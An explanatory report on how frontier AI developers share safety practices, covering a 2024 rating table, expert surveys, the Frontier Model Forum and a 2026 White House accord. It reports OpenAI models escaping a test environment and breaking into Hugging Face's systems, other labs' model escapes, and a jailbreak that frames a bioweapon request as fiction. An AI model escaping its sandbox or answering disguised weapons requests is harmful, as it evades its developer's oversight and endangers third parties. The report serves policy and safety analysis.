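# Sharing safety practices among frontier AI developers: how easy, how useful and how risky it is for each practice

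## What are the nine safety practices, and what does it mean to share them?

Frontier AI developers are companies that train artificial intelligence models at or near the current limit of capability. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), an overview of company safety policies, defines these models as general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced existing models. Few companies build them. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly report card from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, covers nine: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, which are American or have American owners; Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai in China; and Mistral in France.

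These companies compete hard, but they also take steps to keep their models from causing severe harm. In this field, that usually means help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, or a system that escapes its developer's control. The companies' efforts vary widely. In July 2026 the institute's reviewers gave Anthropic the best grade, a C+, and failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The reviewers also found that the four best-placed companies had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development if a model came near a danger threshold.

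A developer has reasons to care about a rival's low grade. Suppose one company trains its model to refuse questions about growing a dangerous virus. Anyone who wants the answer can try another company's model, and if that model is as capable and less guarded, the first company's work does little to protect the public. A model can also do damage before its release. The UK government points out that a high-risk model may cause harm if it leaks, if someone steals it, or while its developer is using it in-house.

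Sometimes the harm falls on another company. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish models and data. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret". The remark is unsurprising, since his business depends on openness. But Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests, whatever weaknesses its own systems had.

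### The nine practices

A safety practice is a repeatable step a developer takes to lower the chance of severe harm from its models. The running example will be one such practice, testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

*Risk assessment* means listing the ways a model could cause severe harm, judging how likely and how bad each would be, and deciding what to do about it. The UK government advises developers to do this before training as well as before release, and to decide in advance which results would lead them to add safeguards or stop. For example, a company might decide to withhold a model if it helps beginners get much further towards growing a pathogen than a search engine does.

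To find out whether a model crosses such a line, developers run *evaluations*, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. For biology, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists things to test: whether the model can explain how to acquire or synthesise a controlled agent, whether it can carry a synthesis through from end to end, and how much it adds to what people can do without AI.

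In *red teaming*, people act as attackers and try to make a model or its safeguards fail under controlled conditions. An evaluator typically puts the same questions to every model, whereas a red team keeps changing its approach until one works. For example, a virologist on the team might present a forbidden request as a scene in a novel. If the model answers, the team has found what the field calls a jailbreak.

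In a *third-party audit*, an outside body examines a model or a developer's safety processes. After the July break-in, OpenAI (2026) asked METR and Redwood Research, two non-profit research groups, to assess how its models had behaved. Such audits should soon be more common. On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The accord provides for an independent auditor to check whether a company's controls work, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The signatories have since agreed to hire one by 31 December 2026, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

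*Alignment techniques* change the model itself so that it behaves as its developer intends. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and further training steers the first model towards answers that the second model scores highly.

*Information security* protects the model and the company's secrets from theft. The main target is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them has the model and can try to train away its safeguards. Typical measures are encryption and tight limits on who may log in to which machine.

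*Incident reporting* means telling a government, rival developers, the people affected or the public that something has gone wrong. In the July case, OpenAI told Hugging Face one day after it detected suspicious activity and told the public a day after that (Avcioglu, 2026, *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*). Kolt and colleagues also want developers to report near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. The public incident databases of 2024 left these out.

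*Segregation of duties*, an old precaution in banking, means dividing knowledge and authority within a company so that no one can alter, release or leak a model alone. For example, an engineer who wants to copy the weights to a new server might need approval from a colleague on a different team with a different manager.

*Background checks* can cover both staff and customers. Before giving new staff access to model weights, a company can check their criminal record and employment history. For customers, developers can adopt the "know your customer" rules that banks use to verify clients' identities. Kolt and colleagues suggest collecting such information from users who want help with biology that could be used for medicine or weapons, such as work on novel pathogens.

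The nine practices overlap. A risk assessment uses the results of evaluations and red teaming, and an auditor may repeat either one. Other lists divide the field differently. The UK government also listed nine processes in 2023, but its nine include labels for AI-generated content and audits of training data.

### What changes hands

Sharing a practice can mean passing on the method, a finding made with it, or a tool. It can also mean doing the work jointly. The test of whether a model can help with biological weapons can be shared in all four ways, and each has different consequences.

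A developer that shares the method provides a protocol that specifies how many participants to recruit, what training they should have, what to compare the model against, how to draw out the model's full ability with extra software or further training, and how to score the answers. The receiving company can then run a test of the same design, but it has to write its own questions and find its own biologists.

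A finding is what a test revealed, for instance that a model helped beginners complete a laboratory step that used to require an expert. If the developer shares this, a rival with a similar model knows to look for the same problem. The rival also learns that the capability is within reach, and if the report leaks, everyone else can learn that too.

The tool here is the question set with its answer key. Sharing it saves the receiver most of the work and makes two companies' scores comparable. It is also the most sensitive thing to share, because a good answer key is itself weapons advice and the test becomes less useful once its questions end up in models' training data.

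Joint work might mean that two companies run the test together, or that each tests the other's model. The company that wrote the questions can then keep them to itself, but each company has to give a competitor access to its model and agree on what the competitor may keep.

Developers have been promising much of this for years. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists best practices for safety, information on attempts to get round safeguards, and technical collaboration, which correspond roughly to methods, findings and joint work. Some of it has happened among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Its *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that they have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols.

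Kolt and colleagues propose that developers share the methods and results of biological risk tests with governments, other developers and independent experts, but share their ways of making a model better at biology only with governments. They concede that the two kinds of information are hard to separate. An advanced alignment technique, for example, is both a safeguard and a gain in capability.

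The four forms fit some practices badly. A company that segregates duties has little to share beyond its method. Background checks produce findings about named people, which a company could hardly send to a competitor. The practice of incident reporting already consists of sharing a finding.

### Four channels

*Open publication* has the widest reach. Small companies, developers in other countries, academics who may spot mistakes, and attackers can all read what a developer puts on the web. Before the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, the UK government encouraged frontier developers to publish their safety policies, partly so that others could adopt the practices in them.

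An *industry body* limits the audience to its members. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and the Forum announced in May 2024 that Amazon and Meta had joined. Members have had a formal agreement on exchanging information since March 2025, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that those three companies have also been planning a separate standards body.

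Some information has to be shared privately to be useful. In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to compare notes on outsiders who train imitation models on the answers of American models, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. Publishing those notes would have tipped off the copiers. Cybersecurity firms have long shared data on attackers in the same way. But private sharing also excludes developers that could use the help. None of the three companies that failed the 2026 index is among the Forum's four founders or the two companies that joined in 2024.

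*Events* such as summits, conferences and workshops can draw a more mixed crowd. People there tend to exchange general information, such as an outline of a method or a statement of intent, though two researchers who meet at a workshop may later send each other something more detailed. Joint declarations also involve a wide range of parties and are similarly vague. Six countries and ten AI companies had backed the "Paris call for AI safety and security" by November 2026, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The signatories agreed to disclose the capabilities and risks of their frontier models and to follow common technical standards. Mistral had signed but Google and Meta had not, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

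In a *direct exchange*, two companies share only with each other. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*, from September 2026, describes a proposed exchange of this kind. According to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other's AI models*, each company would get access to the other's commercial models, probe them for vulnerabilities and unexpected behaviour, and keep none of the data. A contract like this gives each side close control over what the other learns, but the information reaches only one competitor.

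The more widely a developer shares a practice, the less control it usually has over who learns what. But it can share some parts more widely than others. With the biological-weapons test, it could publish the outline of the protocol, give the results to a government and an industry body, and show the questions to a single partner under contract.

Kolt and colleagues would add a condition they call reciprocity, under which developers receive information only if they contribute some. The rule gives companies a reason to join and stops free-riding. It may also exclude the companies with the least to contribute, whose practices probably need the most work.

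### Three measures

Comparing practices as different as a criminal-record check and a training method requires judging each by the same measures. A 2024 table rated all nine practices on three measures, which are still useful if defined slightly more precisely.

A practice is easier to implement when it takes less money, skill and time and exposes the developer that adopts it to less legal risk. Safety benefit is how much the practice reduces the chance or size of severe harm. The downside of sharing is harm caused by sharing the practice, such as a leaked jailbreak or a technique that makes a rival's model more powerful. It excludes the ordinary burden of carrying out the practice, which counts under ease of implementation.

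Sharing a safety practice helps most when the practice works, some developers lack it, and those developers would adopt it if they knew how. Sharing even a very beneficial practice changes little if every developer already follows it competently. It may also change little if developers neglect the practice for reasons other than not knowing how to follow it.

How easy a practice is to implement also doesn't determine how easy it is to share. The biological-weapons test is expensive to run because it requires specialists, time and secure handling of the material, but once the protocol is written, one company can send it to another in an afternoon. An incident report may take a few days to write, since the facts are often in the company's own logs, but it is hard to share with competitors. Kolt and colleagues list what a developer risks by sharing one: commercial secrets, its reputation, legal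 liability, and a disadvantage against rivals that don't disclose. They also warn that a legal duty to disclose the results of safety tests may deter some developers from testing rigorously.

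## How were the nine practices first rated, and how far can the ratings be trusted?

The 2024 table comes from a draft report on cooperation between AI companies, which a pseudonymous author posted on an online forum. The author calls the grades a subjective judgement and gives no method for them. The table is still a convenient place to start, because few larger studies cover all three measures.

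| Practice | Implementation | Safety improvement | Downside of collaborating | Author's reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | easy | moderate | low | none |
| Evaluations | hard | high | high | Hard because safety and capabilities are difficult to separate; high downside because rivals may learn of new capabilities |
| Red teaming | medium | high | low | Medium because of liability |
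| Third-party audits | easy | low | low | none |
| Alignment techniques | hard | high | high | Hard because of liability, and because safety and capabilities are difficult to separate; high downside because of the difficulty of separating them |
| Information security | hard | high | low | Hard because it involves sharing sensitive information |
| Incident reporting | medium | moderate | high | Medium because of liability; high downside because rivals may learn of new capabilities |
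| Segregation of duties | medium | moderate | low | Medium because of liability |
| Background checks | easy | low | low | none |

The author uses "safety improvement" to cover only effects on existential risk, the risk that AI wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Bias and misinformation are outside the scope.

Liability is the reason given most often. The author worries that if several companies develop a practice together and one company's product then harms its customers, a court may hold all of them responsible. Another concern is that sharing could alert rivals. Competitors that hear a model did well on a hard test of laboratory planning may start to pursue the same skill, which drug companies would pay for. Safety is also hard to separate from capabilities. For example, training that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it easier to sell.

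The author recommends publishing most practices openly and sharing evaluations, alignment techniques and cybersecurity practices only within smaller groups. The draft is optimistic overall. The author expects cooperation to reduce industry-wide risk more than improvements at any single company would, unless one company is so far ahead that it makes all the models that matter.

### Gaps and contradictions

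The author gives reasons for nine of the table's 27 grades. Six explain why a practice isn't easy and three explain a high downside. The author gives no reasons for the safety improvement grades and doesn't define what separates "moderate" from "high", so another careful person could grade safety improvement differently and nobody could show who was wrong.

Another problem with the implementation column is that none of its six reasons concerns money, skill or time. Information security is "hard" because it means sharing sensitive information, but a company that never tells anyone about its defences still finds security hard. Evaluations are "hard" because safety and capabilities are difficult to separate, which is hardly a problem for a company testing its own model for its own use. The reason given for segregation of duties is liability, although elsewhere in the draft the author gives a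 more obvious reason, that work slows down when more employees have to coordinate.

So the column seems mostly to measure how hard a practice is to share. An "easy" rating for third-party audits may then only mean that companies can easily tell each other how to arrange one, though the audit itself could still be expensive.

The grades for information security and incident reporting also conflict with the draft's text. The opening summary lists incident reporting among the practices with little downside and information security among the riskier ones, but the table has them the other way round. Each version appears again elsewhere in the draft, so this isn't a simple typing error.

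The summary and the table may differ because the author was rating different things. Companies can agree on what counts as an incident, whom to tell and how quickly without giving anything away, but an actual incident report may reveal what a model can do. The summary's rating fits sharing the reporting method, and the table's rating fits sharing the findings. Similarly, general security advice is harmless to share, while a description of one company's own defences would help an attacker. The author notes that cybersecurity firms publish general practices and keep the details within closed groups. In the table, however, the author counts the sensitivity of security information against ease of implementation and rates the downside of sharing as "low". Sensitivity belongs under downside, since a leak would be a harm caused by sharing.

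The downside column omits some harms that the author worries about in the text: cooperation could turn into collusion, companies could fall into groupthink, and some would leave safety research to others. These harms could affect any of the nine practices, but the author's only reasons for rating a downside as high are alerting rivals and the difficulty of separating safety from capabilities.

### What follows if the ratings are right

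A developer that could share only one practice and took the grades at face value would need to consider only two of the nine, risk assessment and red teaming. Risk assessment does at least as well on all three measures as third-party audits, background checks, segregation of duties and incident reporting. Red teaming does at least as well on all three as evaluations, alignment techniques and information security. Neither beats the other on every measure, because risk assessment is easier to share and red teaming does more for safety.

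Dropping the other seven would be a mistake, because the practices depend on one another. Finding the jailbreak disguised as a scene in a novel does little good unless the company can retrain the model to refuse it, and that retraining is undone if someone steals the weights and trains the model to stop refusing. A risk assessment is mostly guesswork until the company has evaluated what the model can do.

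The ratings describe each practice on its own, but a developer needs to know what a practice would add to those it already has. Suppose 60% of the danger from a model comes from people who use the public version and 40% from people who might steal it. Even perfect red teaming, with every discovered weakness fixed, would not reduce the 40%. After that, a little more security would help more than any amount of extra red teaming, even though red teaming has better ratings.

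The ranking is also fragile because it depends on a single grade, the "low" benefit given to third-party audits, for which the author gives no reason. If that grade were "high", audits would be easy, highly beneficial and safe to share, and would equal or beat all eight other practices. The contradiction over incident reporting and security does not affect which practices come first, because risk assessment and red teaming still lead if those two downside grades are swapped.

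### What larger groups of experts think

That grade looks doubtful next to a survey from the previous year. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) sent 92 experts 50 statements about what leading AI companies should do. Fifty-one experts replied, about half of them from such companies and most of the others from universities, think tanks or other non-profits. They rated each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

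They agreed with nearly all the statements. The average mark was 1.39, and only 4.5% of marks indicated disagreement. Support reached 98% for risk assessments before release, tests for dangerous capabilities, third-party audits of models, red teaming and restrictions on how people can use a model. The statements don't match the nine practices exactly, but each practice has a near equivalent.

| Practice | Safety improvement in the 2024 table | Nearest statement in the survey by Schuett and colleagues | Average mark |
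|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | moderate | Assess risks before release | 1.9 |
| Evaluations | high | Test for dangerous capabilities | 1.9 |
| Red teaming | high | Commission outside red teams | 1.8 |
| Third-party audits | low | Commission outside audits of models | 1.8 |
| Alignment techniques | high | Use the best available techniques | 1.7 |
| Incident reporting | moderate | Report accidents and near misses to governments and other developers | 1.7 |
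| Information security | high | Comply with security standards | 1.5 |
| Segregation of duties | moderate | Require two people for critical decisions | 1.4 |
| Background checks | low | Check directors, executives and key employees | 1.3 |

The clearest conflict is over audits. The wording may explain part of it, because the experts were less keen on audits of how a company governs itself, which scored 1.3. The question was also different, so someone could think audits reduce risk only slightly and still strongly agree that companies should commission them.

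The survey is more informative about sharing. The least popular of its 50 statements, at 0.4, was that developers should notify one another before releasing powerful models. Letting researchers from other developers examine a model before release scored 0.7. This resembles the arrangement that OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating in September 2026. Company employees rated the idea higher than academics did (1.2 against 0.3), but the groups were too small for the difference to be statistically significant. Nobody disagreed with exchanging information about security threats and incidents, which scored 1.5, so the experts evidently didn't object to sharing as such. Because they weren't asked for their reasons, we can't tell whether they thought notifying competitors was a bad idea or merely an unrealistic one.

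At a workshop held alongside the survey, one participant distinguished obstacles to working out a good practice from obstacles to spreading it. The implementation column of the 2024 table mixes the two.

Pacchiardi and Reinstein (2025), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, report that two reviewers rated the survey highly, though one of the reviews involved a minor conflict of interest. In The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025), a reviewer cautioned that the sample probably included too many safety-minded people. The same reviewer doubted that agreement in the abstract is much evidence about practice, and asked whether respondents would still support red teaming or audits that significantly delayed a product. The other reviewer pointed out that many of the statements described things the companies already did or planned to do, so it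 was unsurprising that company employees agreed with them. The employees did give higher ratings on average than the academics, 1.54 against 1.16.

These objections are fair, and they make the high marks less impressive. They matter less for the differences between statements, because a respondent who approves of safety measures in general still has to decide which to approve of most. But seven of the nine practices fall between 1.5 and 1.9, and with about 50 respondents, such gaps are too small to support a firm ranking.

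Another survey, from November 2024, asked more directly about results. Its 76 respondents, specialists in various fields that AI might disrupt, judged whether measures against large-scale risks from general-purpose AI would be effective and technically feasible. Three measures stood out: reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, third-party audits before release, and risk assessments before release. This was the second group of experts to think much better of audits than the table's author did. The first of the three measures consists largely of sharing, but it combines reports and exchanges that may have quite different effects.

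### Scores with definitions

A survey can also define its terms precisely enough for others to dispute the answers. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) did this for 105 areas of technical research. An area was important if solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. It was tractable if an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Respondents rated both from 1 to 5, and the researchers multiplied the two averages.

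Evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers scored 4.67 for importance and 4.33 for tractability, and came second overall with 20.22 out of a possible 25. Several areas of security engineering, such as controlling access and protecting the hardware supply chain, scored high on importance but too low on tractability for a budget of that size. The 2024 table also lists security as valuable but hard. It lists evaluations as hard too, which is compatible with their high tractability score because research on evaluations can be tractable even when a finished test is expensive to run.

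The survey's definitions are better than its data. The researchers invited 515 people and 53 took part, each rating only the areas they knew well. Only three people rated the biological and chemical evaluations, so one different answer could have moved those evaluations several places in the ranking. The survey also covers only technical work, so it leaves out incident reporting, segregation of duties and background checks.

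Two newer studies use the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasoning and then revise their answers. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) asked 24 American experts how feasible and desirable 11 kinds of law and policy were. The most promising were incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards, while mandatory audits were among the least. This is compatible with the enthusiasm for audits in the other surveys, since a person can want companies to commission audits and still think a law requiring them would fail. The experts grew more sceptical about feasibility as the rounds went on.

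The larger and more recent study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), asked 272 experts in late 2025 to estimate the harm from 24 risks over the next five years. They put the chance of a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths, above 10% for 18 of the risks if companies and governments carried on as they were. With "pragmatic mitigations" in place, that number fell to five. Dangerous capabilities were still among the five, but competition between developers, which had started at 16.6%, was not. The experts expected precautions to help, but they judged the whole package at once, so their estimates can't be divided among red teaming, security and the other practices.

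### Grading the harm that sharing can do

The surveys have little to say about the downside of sharing. The most careful attempt to grade it is about countries. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, looked at joint work between rivals such as the United States and China. Instead of a single downside, they graded four:

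| Area of joint work | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival catch up or get ahead | Exposes sensitive information | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ways to verify claims about AI systems | minimal | minimal | minimal to moderate | minimal to moderate |
| Protocols and best practices | minimal | minimal | minimal | minimal |
| Shared infrastructure | minimal to moderate | minimal to moderate | moderate | moderate |
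| Evaluations | minimal to moderate | minimal to moderate | moderate | minimal to moderate |

These grades are also researchers' judgements, not calculated with a formula, but each comes with an argument, so readers can see where they disagree. Sharing evaluations could help a rival because a good test includes methods for drawing out a model's full ability. For example, asking models to "think step by step" began as a way to get better answers on tests, and some developers have since built it into their products. Sensitive information is a problem mainly in tests on subjects such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and much less in tests for biased answers. Rivals have little opportunity for sabotage when they write a set of questions together, but more when they test each other's models, because that requires access to them.

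The row for protocols helps resolve the contradiction in the 2024 draft. Bucknall and colleagues include in it common definitions of an AI incident and common standards for protecting model weights. Writing these together reveals little because they record what all parties already know, though the researchers add that cooperation on security standards must not expose weaknesses in existing systems. So in both incident reporting and security, rivals can share some information safely but should guard other details.

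The 2024 table gives evaluations a high downside, while no grade here goes above "moderate". The two scales have no common unit, so this difference doesn't show that the 2024 table was too pessimistic. Competing companies are also in a different position from competing countries. They may share a government and a legal system, and they have less reason to plant a hidden flaw in a joint project, but they can break competition law by cooperating too closely. The study has no column for that legal risk. It also doesn't examine benefits, so it can't show whether a moderate risk is worth taking.

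None of these studies estimated how much risk falls when one developer shares a practice with another. To estimate this, researchers would need to know which developers lacked the practice, whether they adopted it after a competitor shared it, and what changed as a result.

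## What do frontier developers share today, and through which bodies?

In July 2023 seven AI companies promised the White House they would join or set up forums for shared safety standards and information about risks, according to CMSWire's *Biden Bags Big Seven*. The Frontier Model Forum followed soon after, but its members didn't sign an agreement on sharing safety information until March 2025. That agreement is still the most developed channel between competing frontier developers. In September 2026 six companies signed an accord at the White House, and three of them were also planning a standards body. The Forum's members mainly exchange findings, the standards body would write rules, and the accord mostly commits each company to checking itself.

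### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are taking part in an information-sharing pilot. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a brief published after the first year, lists three kinds of information they can share. *Vulnerabilities* are flaws in a model or its safeguards that someone could exploit, such as jailbreaks or data poisoning, in which an attacker plants material in the training data to change how a model behaves. *Threats* are the people and methods behind attempts to break into a model or manipulate it, such as a hacking group and the route it uses. *Capabilities of concern* are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon, mounting cyberattacks or acting without human direction.

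The Forum argues that narrow categories keep the exchange useful. If members could send anything, the engineers who fix safeguards would have to sort through reports unrelated to their work. If the scope were vague, an important finding might reach nobody, because no one had the job of receiving it. But a lot of safety work fits none of the categories. A better way to vet engineers, or to train a model to be honest, isn't a flaw, a threat or a dangerous capability. Members do share some methods, as the Forum mentioned improved safety protocols in its February 2026 update, but the agreement centres on findings.

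Suppose a red team at one member company finds that the scene-in-a-novel jailbreak works on its model. This counts as a vulnerability, so the company may report it. It has a reason to fix its own model first, because a description of the trick is also a recipe for attacking that model. Then it sends the description through the Forum to the people at other member companies who work on the same kind of safeguard. They may use it in nine ways:

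| Permitted use | What a recipient could do about the trick |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Build up a picture of who is using the trick and how |
| Safe development of models | Generate artificial examples of disguised requests and train the model to refuse them |
| Incident response | Plan what to do if someone obtains real weapons advice this way |
| Model evaluations | Add disguised requests to automated tests and red-team exercises |
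| Safeguards | Adjust the filter on the model's answers so that it catches dangerous content in fiction |
| Safety research | Study why a fictional setting makes refusals less likely |
| Safety guidance | Change company policy so that every new model faces this test |
| Monitoring and detection systems | Flag accounts that send many such requests |
| Vulnerability assessments | Check whether its own products have the same weakness |

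The Forum has also built what it calls a legal and technical architecture to protect members' intellectual property and keep them within antitrust law, which restricts what competitors may tell one another. Its brief gives no details of the architecture, but the limits above help achieve both aims. The nine uses don't include advertising the finder's weakness to the finder's customers or making a model more capable in general, and the three categories don't cover prices, release dates or other commercial plans.

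These limits work better for information about jailbreaks than for information about capabilities. If a member reports that its newest model can carry out a long cyberattack without help, the recipients' engineers will know that the ability is within reach, whatever uses the rules permit.

The agreement is voluntary, and the Forum's brief mentions no minimum contribution for members. A company could apparently receive every warning without sending any. Kolt and colleagues wanted their reciprocity rule to prevent this kind of free-riding.

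The Forum calls its first-year results promising. It says that shared information has led to concrete safety and security improvements across member companies and has helped develop practical resources against misuse, but it offers no figures or examples. Some secrecy is sensible because the details of a jailbreak would help attackers, but a count of reports sent and weaknesses fixed would reveal little of use to them. Without such a count, outsiders can't tell how often members share information.

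They also can't tell whether the exchange helped with the most visible failures of 2026. By the end of September, Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all confirmed that models had escaped from test environments, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's newsletter. All four belong to the pilot. A warning from the first company to notice an escape might have helped the other three, but the Forum's brief doesn't show whether anyone sent one.

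The Forum plans to bring in other frontier companies, look into sharing with governments, and distribute safety tools more widely. This would help developers that probably need the help more than the current six. But adding members also makes it more likely that a jailbreak will leak.

### The planned standards authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want a new body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to set standards on matters such as how thoroughly a company should search for weaknesses before releasing a model. A rival can't learn this from a jailbreak report, which describes only one weakness.

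The idea goes back to July 2026, when Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American organisation that would test the most powerful systems before their public release. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), he modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves.

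Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted a standards body with federal oversight. That plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had advised the president against a standards body. So the three companies decided to go ahead without the government.

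*谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's article for a Chinese financial news site, summarises The Information's report on the plan and lists four tasks for the authority. It would support outside tests of models before release, write rules on how developers report safety and security incidents, spell out what the companies' earlier voluntary promises mean in practice, and set up a system for certifying independent auditors.

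In September the planners were still debating whether the authority should also test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, already runs some model tests. Some members of the working group doubted that the center had the resources for the increasingly complex tests that frontier models need, but nobody had settled how the two bodies would divide the work.

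The authority's scope was also unsettled. It would set the benchmarks for deciding which models are powerful enough to need evaluation. The planners didn't expect the first round to include Meta or many developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify, though their later models could cross the threshold. A developer left out of the first round would avoid evaluation for a while but might have no say in rules it would later have to follow. Leaving out developers of open models also weakens the scheme as a safety measure, because nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it.

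Few experts seem to be independent of the industry, judging by the working group's list of possible scientific advisers. The list includes Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advises the government's testing centre. METR assesses models for developers, so Barnes would help set standards for her own organisation's work. The group hadn't yet approached everyone on its list.

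Enforcement is the biggest gap in the plan. FINRA can fine a brokerage firm or expel it, and expulsion is a serious penalty because American law requires most firms that deal with the public to belong. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises FINRA. Without legal backing, the AI authority would have only the powers its members gave it, and as Stan noted, the companies hadn't said what those powers would be.

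They hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or in early 2027. No reliable report of a launch had appeared by early December 2026, so the authority is still only a plan.

### The White House Accord

Five days after The Information described the plan, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a looser arrangement that Meta supported. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) cites reports that Zuckerberg had pitched the arrangement to the president at a state dinner and then drafted it. Microsoft and Amazon, which belong to the Forum's pilot, attended the meeting but didn't sign.

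Under the accord, each company should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and how they behave, both during training and after release. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, and models that break into systems they weren't meant to enter.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
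3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

If a model leaves its test environment, as OpenAI's models did in July, the controls should raise an alarm. If they don't, the internal team or the auditor should find out why, and the board committee should make sure someone fixes the fault.

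A company could do all this without telling its competitors anything. Only a separate promise to "meet regularly to establish standards and best practices" involves sharing. *AISN #83*, a newsletter from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, suggests that this promise could turn out to be the most important part of the accord, because it may let companies discuss safety without breaking antitrust law. The newsletter is less positive about the four layers, which don't seem to go much further than existing promises. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, had already said they would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's.

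The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". It carries no penalties and puts no agency in charge of compliance. The National Law Review points out that it leaves open who qualifies as an independent auditor, what the auditor must test, and whether anyone outside the company will see the results. A company can currently choose and pay its own auditor and keep the report private.

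*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six companies agreed on dates with a government task force on 3 December 2026. By 31 December each company should form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have its board committee meet by then. The auditors have no deadline to finish their work. Missed dates will reveal a company that does nothing, but a company can meet every date even if its auditor is lenient.

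Companies have also publicly associated themselves with much vaguer statements. On 4 December, executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon attended a reception at Buckingham Palace, where King Charles launched the Dumfries House Principles for AI. One principle is that developers and deployers should share responsibility for foreseeable harms proportionately. The principles aren't meant to shape future regulation, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

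### Objections and replies

Large American companies dominate the Forum's pilot, the planned authority and the accord, and some smaller developers resent this. In September 2026 Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The Straits Times reported that he agreed AI needs guardrails but objected to how the companies were deciding who writes them and whose interests they protect. In November, consistent with this position, Cohere joined Anthropic and OpenAI in signing the Paris call, whose signatories also promise early warnings of danger and some independent testing, according to BetaKit.

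Others worry that the standards authority could become a barrier to entry, especially for developers of open models. Expensive tests before each release would burden a small company far more than Google. Some precautions also don't suit open models, since a developer can't watch for misuse on computers it doesn't control. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, warned that people could see it as "moat digging" when companies lobby for new rules while seeking exemptions from antitrust law, Fladgate reports. Ferguson is now a vice-chair of the task force that is working on the accord.

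Critics in universities and civil society worry more that the companies answer to nobody. Alex Pascal, executive director of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, wants legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. A person who had worked with the Forum doubted that organisations like the standards authority solve much, and thought that companies and policymakers sometimes set up new institutions in response to public concern. Four leading companies had already weakened or dropped their pause promises, which is some evidence for this pessimism.

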